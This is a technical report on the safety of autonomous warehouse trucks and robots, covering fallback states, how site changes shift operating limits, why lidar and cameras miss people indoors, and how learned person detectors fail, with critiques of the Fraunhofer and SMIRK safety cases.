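Another method is to make permission to drive expire unless it is renewed. In industrial safety networks, a timer stops the machine if an expected message does not arrive. The warehouse could handle lighting the same way. A supervisor would confirm at the start of each shift that the lamps are in order, and without that confirmation the trucks would run at 0.3 m/s.

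None of these methods detects unfamiliar clothing reliably, because recognising it would take a second learned system with its own weaknesses. For such attributes, the domain depends on site rules. A robot that relies on learned person detection can therefore only partly meet Koopman and Widen's demand that an autonomous machine enforce its own limits.

### A safe state to fall back to

Once the truck has detected a problem, it can nearly always stop, and it then stays still without power or software. An arm holding a load can lock its joints with brakes, but a vacuum gripper may drop the load if it loses power. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak publication of the European edition of ISO 10218-2, includes a table that links the EU requirements on power failure and falling objects to the clause on end-effectors, the tools at the end of the arm. A designer can choose a gripper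 that stays closed without power, or keep the power on while the control system monitors that the arm does not move.

Stopping the arm also does not free someone it has already trapped, as in the death at the packing plant in Goseong. ISO 10218-2 has a separate clause on moving a robot without drive power.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. The usual response to a machine out of control is to cut its power, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, which creates a new hazard. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the *fail-passive gap*. Conventional machinery standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it is switched off, but a humanoid's safe state is standing still in balance, which requires its control software to keep working.

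The Siemens team built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picked up and put down a small cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. If somebody crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and software on the robot halted the balancing program. The team used established safety components up to the controller, so that any part it could not certify would be in the robot itself.

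The team used a conventional Siemens emergency stop as a comparison. It has about 7 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is low enough for performance level e (PL e), and two switches that cut the power account for about a fifth of that rate. The humanoid relies on its balancing program instead of such switches, and nobody has established the program's failure rate. The robot's computer is not safety-rated either. The team therefore does not claim a performance level for the whole system.

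Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1 second for the robot to halt. This leaves out the longest delay the radio link may have before its timer intervenes, 0.192 seconds, which brings the total to about 1.27 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 metres in that time, more than the cell's shorter side, and the robot may be walking towards them. Halting takes longer if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, because the robot has to finish the step first. Halting too abruptly could make it fall.

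The team planned eight kinds of test, with 20 to 30 trials of each where possible, but has reported results for only one, a lost connection. It interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging for a feasibility study, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The team has not yet reported results for people crossing the light curtain or for the emergency stop.

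The paper's argument about balance is convincing, but it overstates the contrast with other machines by describing stopping as unconditionally safe for conventional machinery, including fixed arms and driverless vehicles. Stopping can drop a load, leave a person trapped or leave a truck blocking a fire exit, so each robot's operating domain should specify a fallback state for each task.

The robot also had a lidar that stopped it in front of obstacles. The team left this function out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level. The maker of a learned person detector could also leave the detector out of the safety argument and use it as an extra precaution, but would then need another means of protecting people.

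### Changes at the site

An operating domain that is correct when the trucks start work can become wrong within a few months. In an illustrative case, a truck travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It stops within 1.05 m, and its scanner field reaches 1.2 m ahead. If the warehouse then recoats the floor and the braking rate falls by half, the truck needs 1.8 m to stop. It would hit someone standing at the edge of the field at almost 1 m/s, even if the scanner detected them immediately.

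Seasonal staff can raise the risk even if the truck and the building stay the same. If temporary workers relabel pallets in the aisles before Christmas and crouch there five times as often as the maker estimated, the collision rate rises from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which reaches the acceptance criterion. They may also wear their own coats, which are new to the detector, and know less about how the trucks behave.

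New racking can reduce the clearance below 500 mm, so the conditions for the rated speed no longer hold. New lamps may change the camera's image even if they are bright enough for people.

The people who see such a change first are often not those who can judge it:

| Change | Who sees it first | Who can judge its effect |
|---|---|---|
| New racking | Warehouse company | Integrator, who planned the routes and clearances |
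| New floor coating | Warehouse company | Integrator, by repeating the braking test |
| Seasonal staff | Warehouse company | Manufacturer, who knows which people and clothes the tests covered |
| Changed lamps | Maintenance contractor | Manufacturer, who has the detector's results at different light levels |
| Retrained detector | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and integrator together |

Fabrico describes a common division of responsibility in which the manufacturer certifies the truck, and the integrator or operating company is responsible for the routes, zones and site risk assessment. For robot arms, ISO says that safety depends on cooperation between designers, manufacturers, suppliers, integrators and users. Neither description covers who notifies whom when an electrician replaces the lamps.

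In practice the warehouse company has to notice when conditions move outside the permitted limits, because nobody else is on site every day. It can do so only if the manufacturer has stated those limits in terms that a supervisor can check. A supervisor with a cheap meter can check "at least 150 lux, measured one metre above the floor" in a few minutes, but has no way to measure "adequate lighting". The handbook for a driverless truck has to cover floor conditions and modifications to the truck, but new lamps are a modification to the building. The manufacturer should therefore explicitly list new lamps, racking, floor coatings and work clothes among the changes that require a new assessment.

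## What makes lidar and cameras miss people indoors?

Lidar and cameras both detect people from reflected light. A lidar supplies its own infrared light, so it misses people who reflect too little of it back or who are outside its beams. An ordinary camera depends on the light in the room, so it can miss people when that light is too weak, too strong or too uneven. Both need a clear line of sight. The conditions below degrade the sensor's measurements, but a learned detector can also fail on a perfect image because of its training.

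### How the sensors measure

The pallet truck's scanner is a single-plane lidar. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) describes such a device. It sends out short infrared pulses and calculates distance from the time they take to return. An echo from a leg 4 m away takes about 27 billionths of a second. A rotating mirror spreads the pulses over a fan of up to 275°. A 3D lidar stacks several such fans at different angles.

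A *time-of-flight camera* lights the whole scene and measures a distance at every pixel. Some models time pulses, as a scanner does. Others vary the brightness of their light in a continuous wave and measure how far the returning wave lags behind. The lag repeats after one full wave, so the distance is unambiguous only up to *c*/2*f*, where *c* is the speed of light and *f* is the wave's frequency. At 20 MHz this limit is 7.5 m, so a person 8 m away can appear to be 0.5 m away.

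A *stereo camera* measures distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the lenses are a distance *B* apart, have a focal length of *f* pixels, and the point shifts by *d* pixels between the images, the point's distance is *fB*/*d*. For example, if *f* is 600 pixels and *B* is 10 cm, a person 4 m away shifts by 15 pixels. A matching error of one pixel changes the result by almost 30 cm at 4 m and by more than a metre at 8 m. IEC lists low contrast and periodic structure as effects that makers must consider for this method. A plain black coat has few points to match, and the identical uprights of a rack are easy to mismatch.

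With a single camera, software has to estimate how far away a person is, for example from their apparent size or from where their feet touch the floor. If a pallet hides the feet, the software can't use the second clue.

### Dark clothing and distance

Cloth scatters most of the light it reflects. *LiDAL* (2019), a simulation study of locating people indoors with light, puts the scattered share at about 91% for cotton. The scattered light spreads out, so the part that reaches the lidar falls with the square of the distance. For cloth that faces the lidar and fills its beam, the received power is

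*P* = *P*₀ × *ρ* × *A* / (π*R*²)

where *P*₀ is the emitted power, *ρ* the reflectance of the cloth, *A* the area of the receiver and *R* the distance. The formula ignores losses in the lens and the air. Because the lidar needs a minimum power to register an echo, its range grows with the square root of the reflectance. Cloth that reflects a quarter as much light halves the range.

Annex A of IEC's Part 3 gives the infrared reflectance, between 780 and 1,100 nm, of the darkest clothing that sensors in each performance class should be able to detect. The table applies these values to a lidar that can only just detect cloth of 10% reflectance at 10 m.

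| Performance class | Lowest reflectance, clothing on part of the body | Range (illustrative) | Lowest reflectance, average for the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 m | 10% |
| B | 7% | 8.4 m | 9% |
| C | 4% | 6.3 m | 7% |
| D to F | 2% | 4.5 m | 6% |

Fiessler Elektronik's *FLSC Betriebsanleitung*, the manual for an older scanner, allows a rough check of the square-root rule. It gives a range of 4 m at 1.8% reflectance and 15 m at 20%, though the 15 m is for a warning field that does not count as a safety function. Starting from the 4 m figure, the rule predicts 13.3 m at 20%. Simulators may not follow the rule. *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine* (2022) makes the required reflectance rise in direct proportion to distance, which would reduce the range for 2% cloth from 4.5 m to 2 m. Underestimating the range is cautious, but a maker who relied on this simulation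 would not learn the lidar's real range.

The class A limit is less cautious than it looks. IEC took the median reflectance of a set of clothing measurements, 58%, and subtracted three standard deviations of about 16% each to get about 10%. But the measurements include cloth at 4%, and they cover clothes typically worn in public, not workwear.

The whole-body values are based on people wearing a mix of light and dark clothes. The 6% for class D represents someone with about half the body in cloth that reflects 2% of the light, half in cloth that reflects 10%, and a little bare skin. A worker dressed entirely in the 2% cloth would average about 3%, which shortens the range by 30%.

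Skin is easier for a lidar to detect, because it reflects 20 to 45% of light at lidar wavelengths. Its reflectance varies more in visible light, from 5 to 45% at the blue end and from 7 to 65% at the red end, so skin tone affects a camera's image more than a lidar's echo. Clothes reflect about 17% of visible light on average, far below their infrared median, so many clothes that look dark return plenty of infrared light. Others do not, and a supervisor cannot tell them apart by eye.

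In *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Arora, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) recorded 17 people on a mock shop floor with a 32-line lidar at the base of a robot arm. Very dark clothes left holes in the lidar's images even close to the robot. In one case the lidar registered a worker's reflective vest but none of the black cotton around it. The team did not report how often this happened, and 13 motion-capture cameras filled the room with infrared light, which may have affected the lidar. Black and cotton were the most common clothing colour and fabric among the participants, so the problem does not require unusual clothing.

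Arora and colleagues recommend reflective vests and helmets, which help, but a narrow strip can fall between two lidar beams. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) calculates that a lidar is certain to hit a vertical strip 5 cm wide only up to about 3.6 m away, and test results from 863 views of people in vests matched this. The robots were for orchards, but the geometry is the same indoors. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) warns that retro-reflectors can also dazzle the scanner if they are less than 1 m from the edge of the protective field. If the designer cannot avoid them, they have to add 200 mm to the field.

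### Shiny surfaces, steam and stray light

Most lidars cannot distinguish a missing echo from free space. Polished metal reflects the beam away at an angle, so if a worker carries a steel panel in front of his legs, the scanner may detect neither the panel nor his legs. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) measured the effect outdoors. Between 30 and 50 m, a lidar registered a single point on the front of a car without a number plate, although it detected a person at up to 64 m. These results don't provide a comparable figure for indoor surfaces. A mirror makes the scanner register reflected objects in the wrong place. Glass lets most of the beam through when hit squarely but reflects more of it at a shallow angle, so the echo from somebody behind a glass door can fade as a lidar-equipped truck approaches along the wall.

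Light can also return by several routes. *HaloTouch* (2025) explains that when a time-of-flight camera faces a corner, some light comes straight back and some bounces off the other wall first. The two delayed waves add up to a single delayed wave, so the camera reports one wrong distance. Suppose a person stands beside a white wall, 3 m from a 20 MHz camera, and light reflected off the wall arrives as if from 4 m, with 40% of the strength of the direct light (all figures illustrative). The camera places the person 27 cm too far away. A robot arm that allows only 2 cm for this error would keep too little distance from the person.

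Steam and dust weaken the lidar's light on the way out and back. If a cloud removes half the light in each direction, the echo has a quarter of its normal strength, and cloth that reflects 8% of the light is as hard to detect as cloth that reflects 2% in clear air. Particles near the lidar also return echoes. Designers can filter these out, but this carries the same risk of removing a person as filtering out loose plastic wrap. Measurements of lidar in fog come largely from road research, and they are of little use for predicting how lidar performs in a plume of steam from a floor cleaner, which is small, dense and close.

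Forty trucks with identical scanners can also interfere with one another. *Recovering Parametric Scenes from Very Few Time-of-Flight Pixels* (2025) aimed nine miniature sensors at the same spot and found interference about 25% of the time. The effect resembled ambient light and, according to the paper, should be rare in practice because sensors seldom all point at one place. Neighbouring SICK microScan3 scanners can be set to slightly different rotation times so that stray pulses do not keep arriving at the same point in the scan.

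Ambient light can indirectly lead a robot to miss people, because it causes false alarms that developers then try to suppress. In *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025), moderate changes in lighting did no harm, but a halogen lamp rich in infrared sharply increased false alarms. False alarms only stop the robot needlessly, but suppressing them tends to suppress weak detections too. In the same study, calibrating the system cut false alarms from 92% to 0.2%, while the share of objects detected fell from 99.6% to 79%.

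### People above and below the scan plane

No single height lets a scanner with one horizontal plane detect every object. *Parse Geometry from a Line* (2016) simulated scans of indoor scenes. A plane 20 cm above the floor missed chair seats and the top of a stove, and a plane at 80 cm missed chair seats and low rubbish bins.

SICK's S3000 manual describes a similar compromise for detecting people. If the scan plane is higher than 300 mm, somebody may crawl under it, and a person lying flat could be almost entirely below it. Places open to the public may need a height of 200 mm. But the beams spread apart with distance, and in a fixed installation at the coarse 70 mm setting, a low scanner can miss an ankle because its beams pass on either side. SICK therefore requires a height of at least 300 mm for that setting, so that the beams meet the thicker calf. On a moving vehicle, the coarse setting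 is sufficient because the scanner moves.

The scan plane also passes under raised loads. If a forklift holds a pallet at chest height across the aisle, the pallet truck could hit the load and push it onto someone on the other side. The S3000 manual's method for calculating the protective field uses only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption that a person will recognise the danger and stand still. That assumption fails for the worker who leans out for a label, because he doesn't recognise the danger and is moving.

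A 3D lidar covers more heights than a 2D one, but *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) points out that if it sits on top of the robot, the robot's body can hide the floor directly ahead. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a system that covers such gaps by projecting a line of light onto the floor beside the robot and using a camera to detect breaks in it. The line was harder to detect when it came from LEDs instead of a laser, particularly on floors or near objects of a similar colour.

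### Light, blur and dirt on a camera

A camera can record only a limited range of brightness in each exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that the aisle has 200 lux and the sunlit floor at a dock door has 50,000 lux. Pale concrete in the sun that reflects 40% of the light is then 2,000 times as bright as a coat in the aisle that reflects 5%. A camera with a range of 1,000 to 1 cannot capture both. If it exposes for the door, a worker in the aisle comes out black, and if it exposes for the aisle, anyone standing in the doorway is washed out to white.

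Lamp flicker is harder to notice. Many lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second on a 50 Hz supply. A camera that takes ten images a second with a one-millisecond exposure catches the lamps at almost the same point in their cycle every time. If the camera and lamps are slightly out of step, the images slowly grow lighter and darker, and a truck can travel several metres while they are dark. A ten-millisecond exposure covers a whole cycle and removes the flicker, but it adds motion blur. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a truck turning at 45° a second smears the image by about 5 pixels. In a dim aisle that needs a 30-millisecond exposure, the smear grows to 14 pixels, almost half the width of a person 10 m away.

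Amplifying a dark image instead of lengthening the exposure amplifies the noise along with the signal. With a quarter of the light, the signal is about half as strong relative to the random variation in the light.

Dirt on a lens spreads light across the image and lowers the contrast, most of all when the sun shines on it. Because the dirt is out of focus, it seldom appears as a spot. SICK's microScan3 laser scanner can report a contaminated cover, although its manual forbids using that output for safety functions. An ordinary camera has no equivalent, so software has to infer the dirt from the image. Contrast also depends on the background. A dark coat is easy to detect against a white wall but nearly invisible against a pallet wrapped in black plastic.

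These effects all follow from optics, but it is much less certain how often they cause a sensor to miss a person indoors. Tests of glare and low light have mostly used road scenes, where people are farther away and backgrounds differ.

### A comparison in a warehouse

*Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues, 2021) compared sensors in a food factory's warehouse and scored each detector by average precision, which combines misses and false alarms in one number. The table shows the strongest overall detector for each kind of sensor.

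| Sensor | Busy open area | Narrow storage room |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner near the floor | 74% | 91% |
| 3D lidar, detector trained on road data | 83% | 90% |
| 3D lidar, detector retrained for the site | 94% | 98% |
| Camera with colour and depth | 91% | 99% |

The floor-level scanner did well in the storage room, where one or two people stood upright. In the busy area, pushcarts, brooms and the forks of other vehicles blocked its view, and some people sat or knelt. Only the methods that used the colour and depth camera seemed to detect people reliably in any posture, including lying on the floor, but this observation was not backed by measurements.

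Nearby objects caused other errors. One older lidar method, which groups neighbouring points into objects, fell from 77% in the open area to 13% in the storage room because it could not separate people from walls or from the robot's own handlebar. A simple camera method fell from 93% in the storage room to 69% in the busy area. It used the depth readings around a person to estimate their distance, and when a cart was in front of them, many of those readings were of the cart.

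The scores probably overstate how well the sensors detect people. They come from three labelled minutes of more than 55 hours of recordings, and the team left out people who were so hidden that they returned fewer than seven lidar points. Those people are among the most important to count in a safety assessment.

When racking hides a person completely, no sensor on the truck can detect them. The truck needs 1.05 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so if a worker steps out from behind a rack closer than that, it cannot stop in time even if it detects him immediately. Reducing this risk requires a lower speed, a wider clearance or a sensor mounted elsewhere.

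### Can one sensor cover for another?

Combining sensors works well when their weaknesses differ. A camera can detect black trousers in good light, and a lidar works in the dark. But when Linder and colleagues simply merged the detections of all three sensors, they got 0.89 on a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.94 for the camera alone. Merging found more people, but the score fell because each sensor added its own false alarms. The result is therefore more encouraging than it looks for a truck that stops whenever any sensor reports a person, as long as the needless stops are tolerable in the warehouse.

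A more serious objection is that some conditions impair both sensors at once. In the earlier example, the scanner misses one person in 1,000 on average and the camera misses one in 100, so together they would miss one in 100,000 if their misses were independent. But if one encounter in 100 happens in steam, where the scanner misses one person in ten and the camera one in two, the pair misses at least one person in 2,000, or 50 times as many. Each sensor can still have the same average miss rate. All these figures are illustrative.

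Steam is one of several conditions that can impair both the camera and the lidar. Racking blocks the line of sight of every optical sensor on the truck. Low sun through a dock door overexposes the camera and adds infrared background to the lidar. Black cotton clothing in a dim aisle reflects little light to either sensor. One splash of dirty water can cover both lenses, and a plastic sheet can hide a person's shape from the camera and reflect the lidar's laser away.

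Software can give less weight to a sensor when its data look unreliable. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested this with a depth camera and a motion sensor on the worker's hand. The system predicted which part a worker would pick up, rather than detecting people. Disturbing the camera data lowered accuracy by 8% with the full weighting and by 11 to 13% with parts of it removed. The weighting limited the loss, but only because the hand sensor still worked. The same five participants supplied the training and test data.

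A sensor based on different physics shares fewer weaknesses with lidar and cameras. In *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics*, Barros, Fraga-Lamas and colleagues (2024) detected people in a laboratory by their heat. Their system missed people in 17 of the 1,057 images that contained them and classified 97% of all images correctly. Always reporting a person would have been correct for 95%, because only 57 images were empty. Part of the method compares successive images to find movement, which would not work unchanged on a moving truck. The IEC adds that a person's surface temperature varies with clothing and surroundings, and that glass, metal and wet surfaces reflect heat. In a cold store, a thick coat could leave little heat for a thermal camera to detect.

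Combining sensors is worthwhile, but the maker has to test them together in the same conditions, because their separate miss rates don't show how often they fail at the same time.

### Triggering conditions and countermeasures

The fourth column lists possible signs, inferred from the mechanisms. A maker would have to test whether they work on a particular robot.

| Triggering condition | Mechanism | Affected sensor | Sign the robot could detect | Countermeasure |
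|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cotton or other dark clothing | Too little light returns | Lidar, time-of-flight camera | Holes in the distance image | Shorter protective range, reflective vests |
| Polished metal, mirrors, glass | Light reflects away or returns from the wrong place | Lidar, time-of-flight camera | No echo where the map has a wall | Matte film at scanner height |
| Corners and white walls | Direct and indirect light mix | Time-of-flight camera | Disagreement with the scanner | Larger separation distance |
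| Steam and dust | Particles scatter and absorb light | Lidar and all cameras | Many short echoes, pale image | Extraction, lower speed, radar |
| Identical sensors nearby | Foreign pulses arrive | Lidar, time-of-flight camera | Readings that vanish in the next scan | Different rotation times |
| Retro-reflectors near the protective field | Strong echo dazzles the receiver | Lidar | Unusually strong echo | 1 m of clearance or 200 mm of extra field |
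| Crouching, leaning or lying person | Body is above or below the plane | Single-plane scanner | None | Second plane, 3D lidar, camera |
| Low sun through a dock door | Overexposure, infrared background | All cameras, lidar | Saturated pixels, high background light | Door curtains, lower speed |
| Lamp flicker | Exposure falls in the dark part of the cycle | Ordinary and stereo cameras | Brightness that rises and falls regularly | Exposure over a full cycle, flicker-free lamps |
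| Low light | Noise or long exposure | Ordinary and stereo cameras | High amplification, long exposure | More lamps, infrared lighting |
| Fast turns | Motion blur | Ordinary and stereo cameras | Turning rate multiplied by exposure time | Slower turns |
| Dirt on a lens or cover | Light scatters across the image | All cameras, lidar | Contamination signal, lasting loss of contrast | Cleaning, test markers in the aisles |
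| Dark clothes on a dark background | Little contrast | Ordinary and stereo cameras | None that is reliable | Light-coloured vests, lidar |
| Racking, carts and raised forks | No line of sight | All sensors on the truck | Blind corner on the map, blocked field of view | Lower speed at rack ends, ceiling sensors |

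## How do learned person detectors fail, and what evidence counts?

A learned detector can miss a person in a sharp, well-lit image because its behaviour depends on its training data. Accuracy scores for single images are a poor guide to whether the robot will stop. The most useful evidence is an estimate of how likely the detector is to miss a person for so long that the robot can no longer stop in time.

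### Errors without a bug

The pallet truck's detector is in effect a very large formula. Training adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit the labels on a set of images. For each new image, the detector computes boxes that may contain people and a score between 0 and 1 for each box. The software keeps the boxes that score above a threshold.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK uses a detector of this kind, with about 7.5 million parameters and a threshold of 0.448. A slight change in shadow or angle can lower a pedestrian's score from 0.45 to 0.44, in which case the system no longer detects the pedestrian and the car may not brake.

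When the detector misses the worker, the code is correct, and nobody can point to the parameter that should have been different. A programmer can fix a reversed comparison and expect the error not to return, but retraining changes many parameters at once, so the new detector may find this worker and miss another whom the old one found. Under ISO 21448, the miss is a performance insufficiency.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, extends the chain from triggering condition to harm back to the cause of the insufficiency, which lies in the training data or the model's design. Burton calls the model's wrong output an error, which becomes a failure only if the software and sensors that come after the model don't compensate for it.

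The triggering condition may have no name, since a miss can depend on a particular mix of posture, pallet texture and shadow. Developers can respond by testing robustness, meaning how much an image can change before the output becomes wrong. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, gives the example of a requirement that a tiny, precisely limited amount of noise may cause at most 0.01% new errors. This test does not require naming the trigger, but it covers only one kind of change, and a detector that tolerates noise may still fail when somebody bends down.

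### Four kinds of failure

*Rare postures and clothing* are the most familiar problem. Kurzidem and colleagues found that detectors struggled with a person bending to tie a shoe and a person behind a large box. They also warn about clothes that change a person's outline, such as a fire-protection suit. Common image datasets mostly show people standing or walking, so a detector trained on them is biased towards those postures.

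*A shift between sites* can make a good detector perform poorly. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) applied a widely used detector, YOLOv8m-Pose, to recordings of pedestrians from elevated cameras. Its recall, the share of people it detected, was 43% in one scene, 26% in another, and 9% in a sample of six images from a camera that pointed almost straight down. The pedestrians were not warehouse workers, so these figures don't predict the miss rate in an aisle, but they show that a warehouse could not rely on a detector's old test results after moving it from the truck to the ceiling. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) took the safer approach for an industrial crane by retraining several lidar detectors on data from the site and evaluating them separately by distance.

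A change of lighting can have a similar effect. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, includes a manual check of 300 images in which recall fell at night while precision (the share of detections that really are people) stayed high. If a warehouse dims its lamps, staff might therefore notice no increase in needless stops even though the trucks are missing more people.

*Misplaced confidence* means that a detector's scores do not match the real chance that its detections are correct. As Burton explains, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Developers can adjust the scores after training to match the observed error rate, but the adjustment is only right on average for the test images and may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. It also helps little with the crouching worker, because if the detector proposes no box for him, the truck has no low score to respond to.

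Errors that persist across successive images matter most for stopping. Borg and colleagues ran their detector at ten images a second, and on their independent test data it missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 m. If misses were independent of each other, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high. Successive images show the same person in nearly the same posture and against nearly the same background, so one miss makes the next more likely.

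### Why average precision misleads

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1. Lowering a detector's threshold raises recall and tends to lower precision, because the detector accepts weaker detections. Average precision is a fair way to rank detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold.

Average precision summarizes a detector's performance across confidence thresholds, but the truck runs at only one. The metric also penalizes false alarms, which only stop the truck needlessly. It gives a missed person 2 m away the same weight as one 30 m away, and it counts ten scattered misses the same as ten consecutive misses of the same person.

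SMIRK's results show that average precision can be a poor measure of safety. The system includes a check that discards detections unlike the training images. On the developers' test data, the check increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 173 to 193, but average precision rose from 0.994 to 0.995 because false detections fell. Between the developers' data and the independent test data, the share of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m rose about 18-fold, from 0.18% to 3.2%, while average precision fell only from 0.995 to 0.988.

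The score also depends on how well the boxes fit. Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct if the overlap between the computed box and the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Detecting a pedestrian with a badly fitting box therefore counts as a false detection, although braking would be the right response. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend absolute numbers of misses and false detections instead, and caution that systematic errors can remain even when average precision is high.

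### A measure based on stopping distance

A better measure for the truck is the chance that a person in its protective zone goes undetected until the truck is too close to stop. The number of images in which the detector can still prevent a collision is

*n* = *f* × (*D* − *S*) / *v*

where *f* is the number of images per second, *D* the distance at which the person first comes into view, *S* the stopping distance and *v* the speed. The truck takes ten images a second and needs 1.05 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the worker leans out 3 m ahead and stays there, *n* is 13. The truck fails to stop only if the detector misses him in all 13 images.

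Suppose the detector misses a crouching person in 1% of images, and a crouching person is in a truck's path once per 1,000 hours, or 200 times a year across the fleet. The table shows what this miss rate implies under different assumptions. All figures are illustrative.

| Relation between successive images | Chance of missing the person throughout | Failures to stop per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
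| Independent errors | 0.01¹³ = 10⁻²⁶ | Practically none |
| One worker in 200 is missed in every image, the others in 0.5% of images independently | 0.5% | 1 |
| Fully correlated errors | 1% | 2 |

The same miss rate per image can produce no failures or two a year, depending on how strongly the misses are correlated. Full correlation gives the figure in the maker's first risk assessment, one miss in 100 encounters. This is the worst case, because the chance of missing the worker in all 13 images cannot exceed the chance of missing them in any given image. In practice, the worker grows larger in the image and the angle changes as the truck approaches, so the real figure is probably below 1%. It may not be far below, because a few people whom the detector always misses are enough to keep it high, as the middle row shows.

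Only tests of whole encounters can show where a detector falls between these extremes. The maker should therefore count the encounters in which the truck would have failed to stop, and report them separately for crouching people, each type of clothing and each site.

At 0.75 m/s the truck stops within 0.34 m and the detector gets 35 images instead of 13. If misses are fully correlated across images, the extra images don't help. The detector still misses one crouching worker in 100, although the worker has longer to get away. Filters against false alarms can increase the danger by delaying braking. If the software waits for three detections in a row before it brakes, the truck travels another 0.3 m, and each missed image restarts the count. The maker should separately count encounters that begin within the stopping distance.

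### The Fraunhofer prototype

In its own calculation, the Fraunhofer team assumes that errors are independent. The team's prototype monitors a robot arm in a mock production hall where workers walk freely and driverless vehicles deliver goods. The arm must stop when a person enters the monitored area but keep working when a vehicle does. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so that one can cover for another whose view is blocked. A publicly available detector looks for people and vehicles, and conventional software that responds to movement acts as a backup.

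Kurzidem and colleagues followed the development cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. They set safety requirements, specified and collected data, chose algorithms, measured performance and looked for ways to reduce the remaining errors. Each weakness they found led to another round of this cycle. They consider it infeasible to write a complete specification at the start.

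The team's main requirement was that the detector miss people rarely enough to meet performance level b, which means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The detector missed 1,897 (25%) of the 7,532 people labelled in the 2,520 test images. The team had included many difficult cases, such as completely covered people, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

The white paper then combines nine successive images. The chance of missing somebody in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵. The team states that this works only if the images are statistically independent and there are no systematic errors. The white paper's own examples break that condition, because a person tying a shoe stays down for longer than it takes to capture nine images (less than a second at ten images a second). If the errors were fully correlated, nine images would be no better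 than one, and the detector would still miss about a quarter of the people in the test set.

The calculation also compares a chance per encounter with a limit per hour, which is correct if one person an hour enters the area. With 60 people an hour, the same method would require 12 images instead of nine. This small correction matters far less than the assumption of independence.

The movement software is more promising for detecting people in unusual postures, because it responds to a crouching person who moves as readily as to a walking one. However, it cannot detect someone who keeps still, and it would need to be adapted for a camera on a moving truck. The team left further countermeasures to the next round, so the white paper gives no miss rate for an improved system.

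### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is an older but more complete precedent. Borg and colleagues published the software, the data and the whole safety argument in 2022, when ISO 21448 was new. They combined that standard with AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence for a learned component.

A simulated radar first reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the detection must pass the check for unfamiliar images and a few rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians in mid-air, before the car brakes.

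The simulator supplied eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three, tested it on two others and kept the last three for verification by engineers from a different company. The table gives the verification results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
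| Images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with the check meets every requirement, but their results use a limit of 3% for the last row, while the written requirement allows only 1%. Neither version meets all the written limits, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the version with the check misses too many people in succession.

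A construction worker, the only man in the verification data, accounted for 92% of the additional misses. The check raised the number of images in which the system missed him from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600. His work clothes are a likely reason, since the three training figures wore casual or business clothes, although the paper concentrates on the results for children. The car braked for him in all four of the complete driving tests in which he appeared. Warehouse operators would still have to take the result seriously, because most people near their trucks wear work clothes.

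The check suits SMIRK better than it would suit the truck. A car that brakes for no reason can cause a fatal crash, and its driver can often brake for a pedestrian the system misses. The truck has no driver, and a needless stop is usually harmless. Its maker should therefore choose a low threshold and avoid filters that can overrule a detection. The check was also unreliable at short range, so the developers switched it off within 10 m, a range that covers the truck's whole stopping distance.

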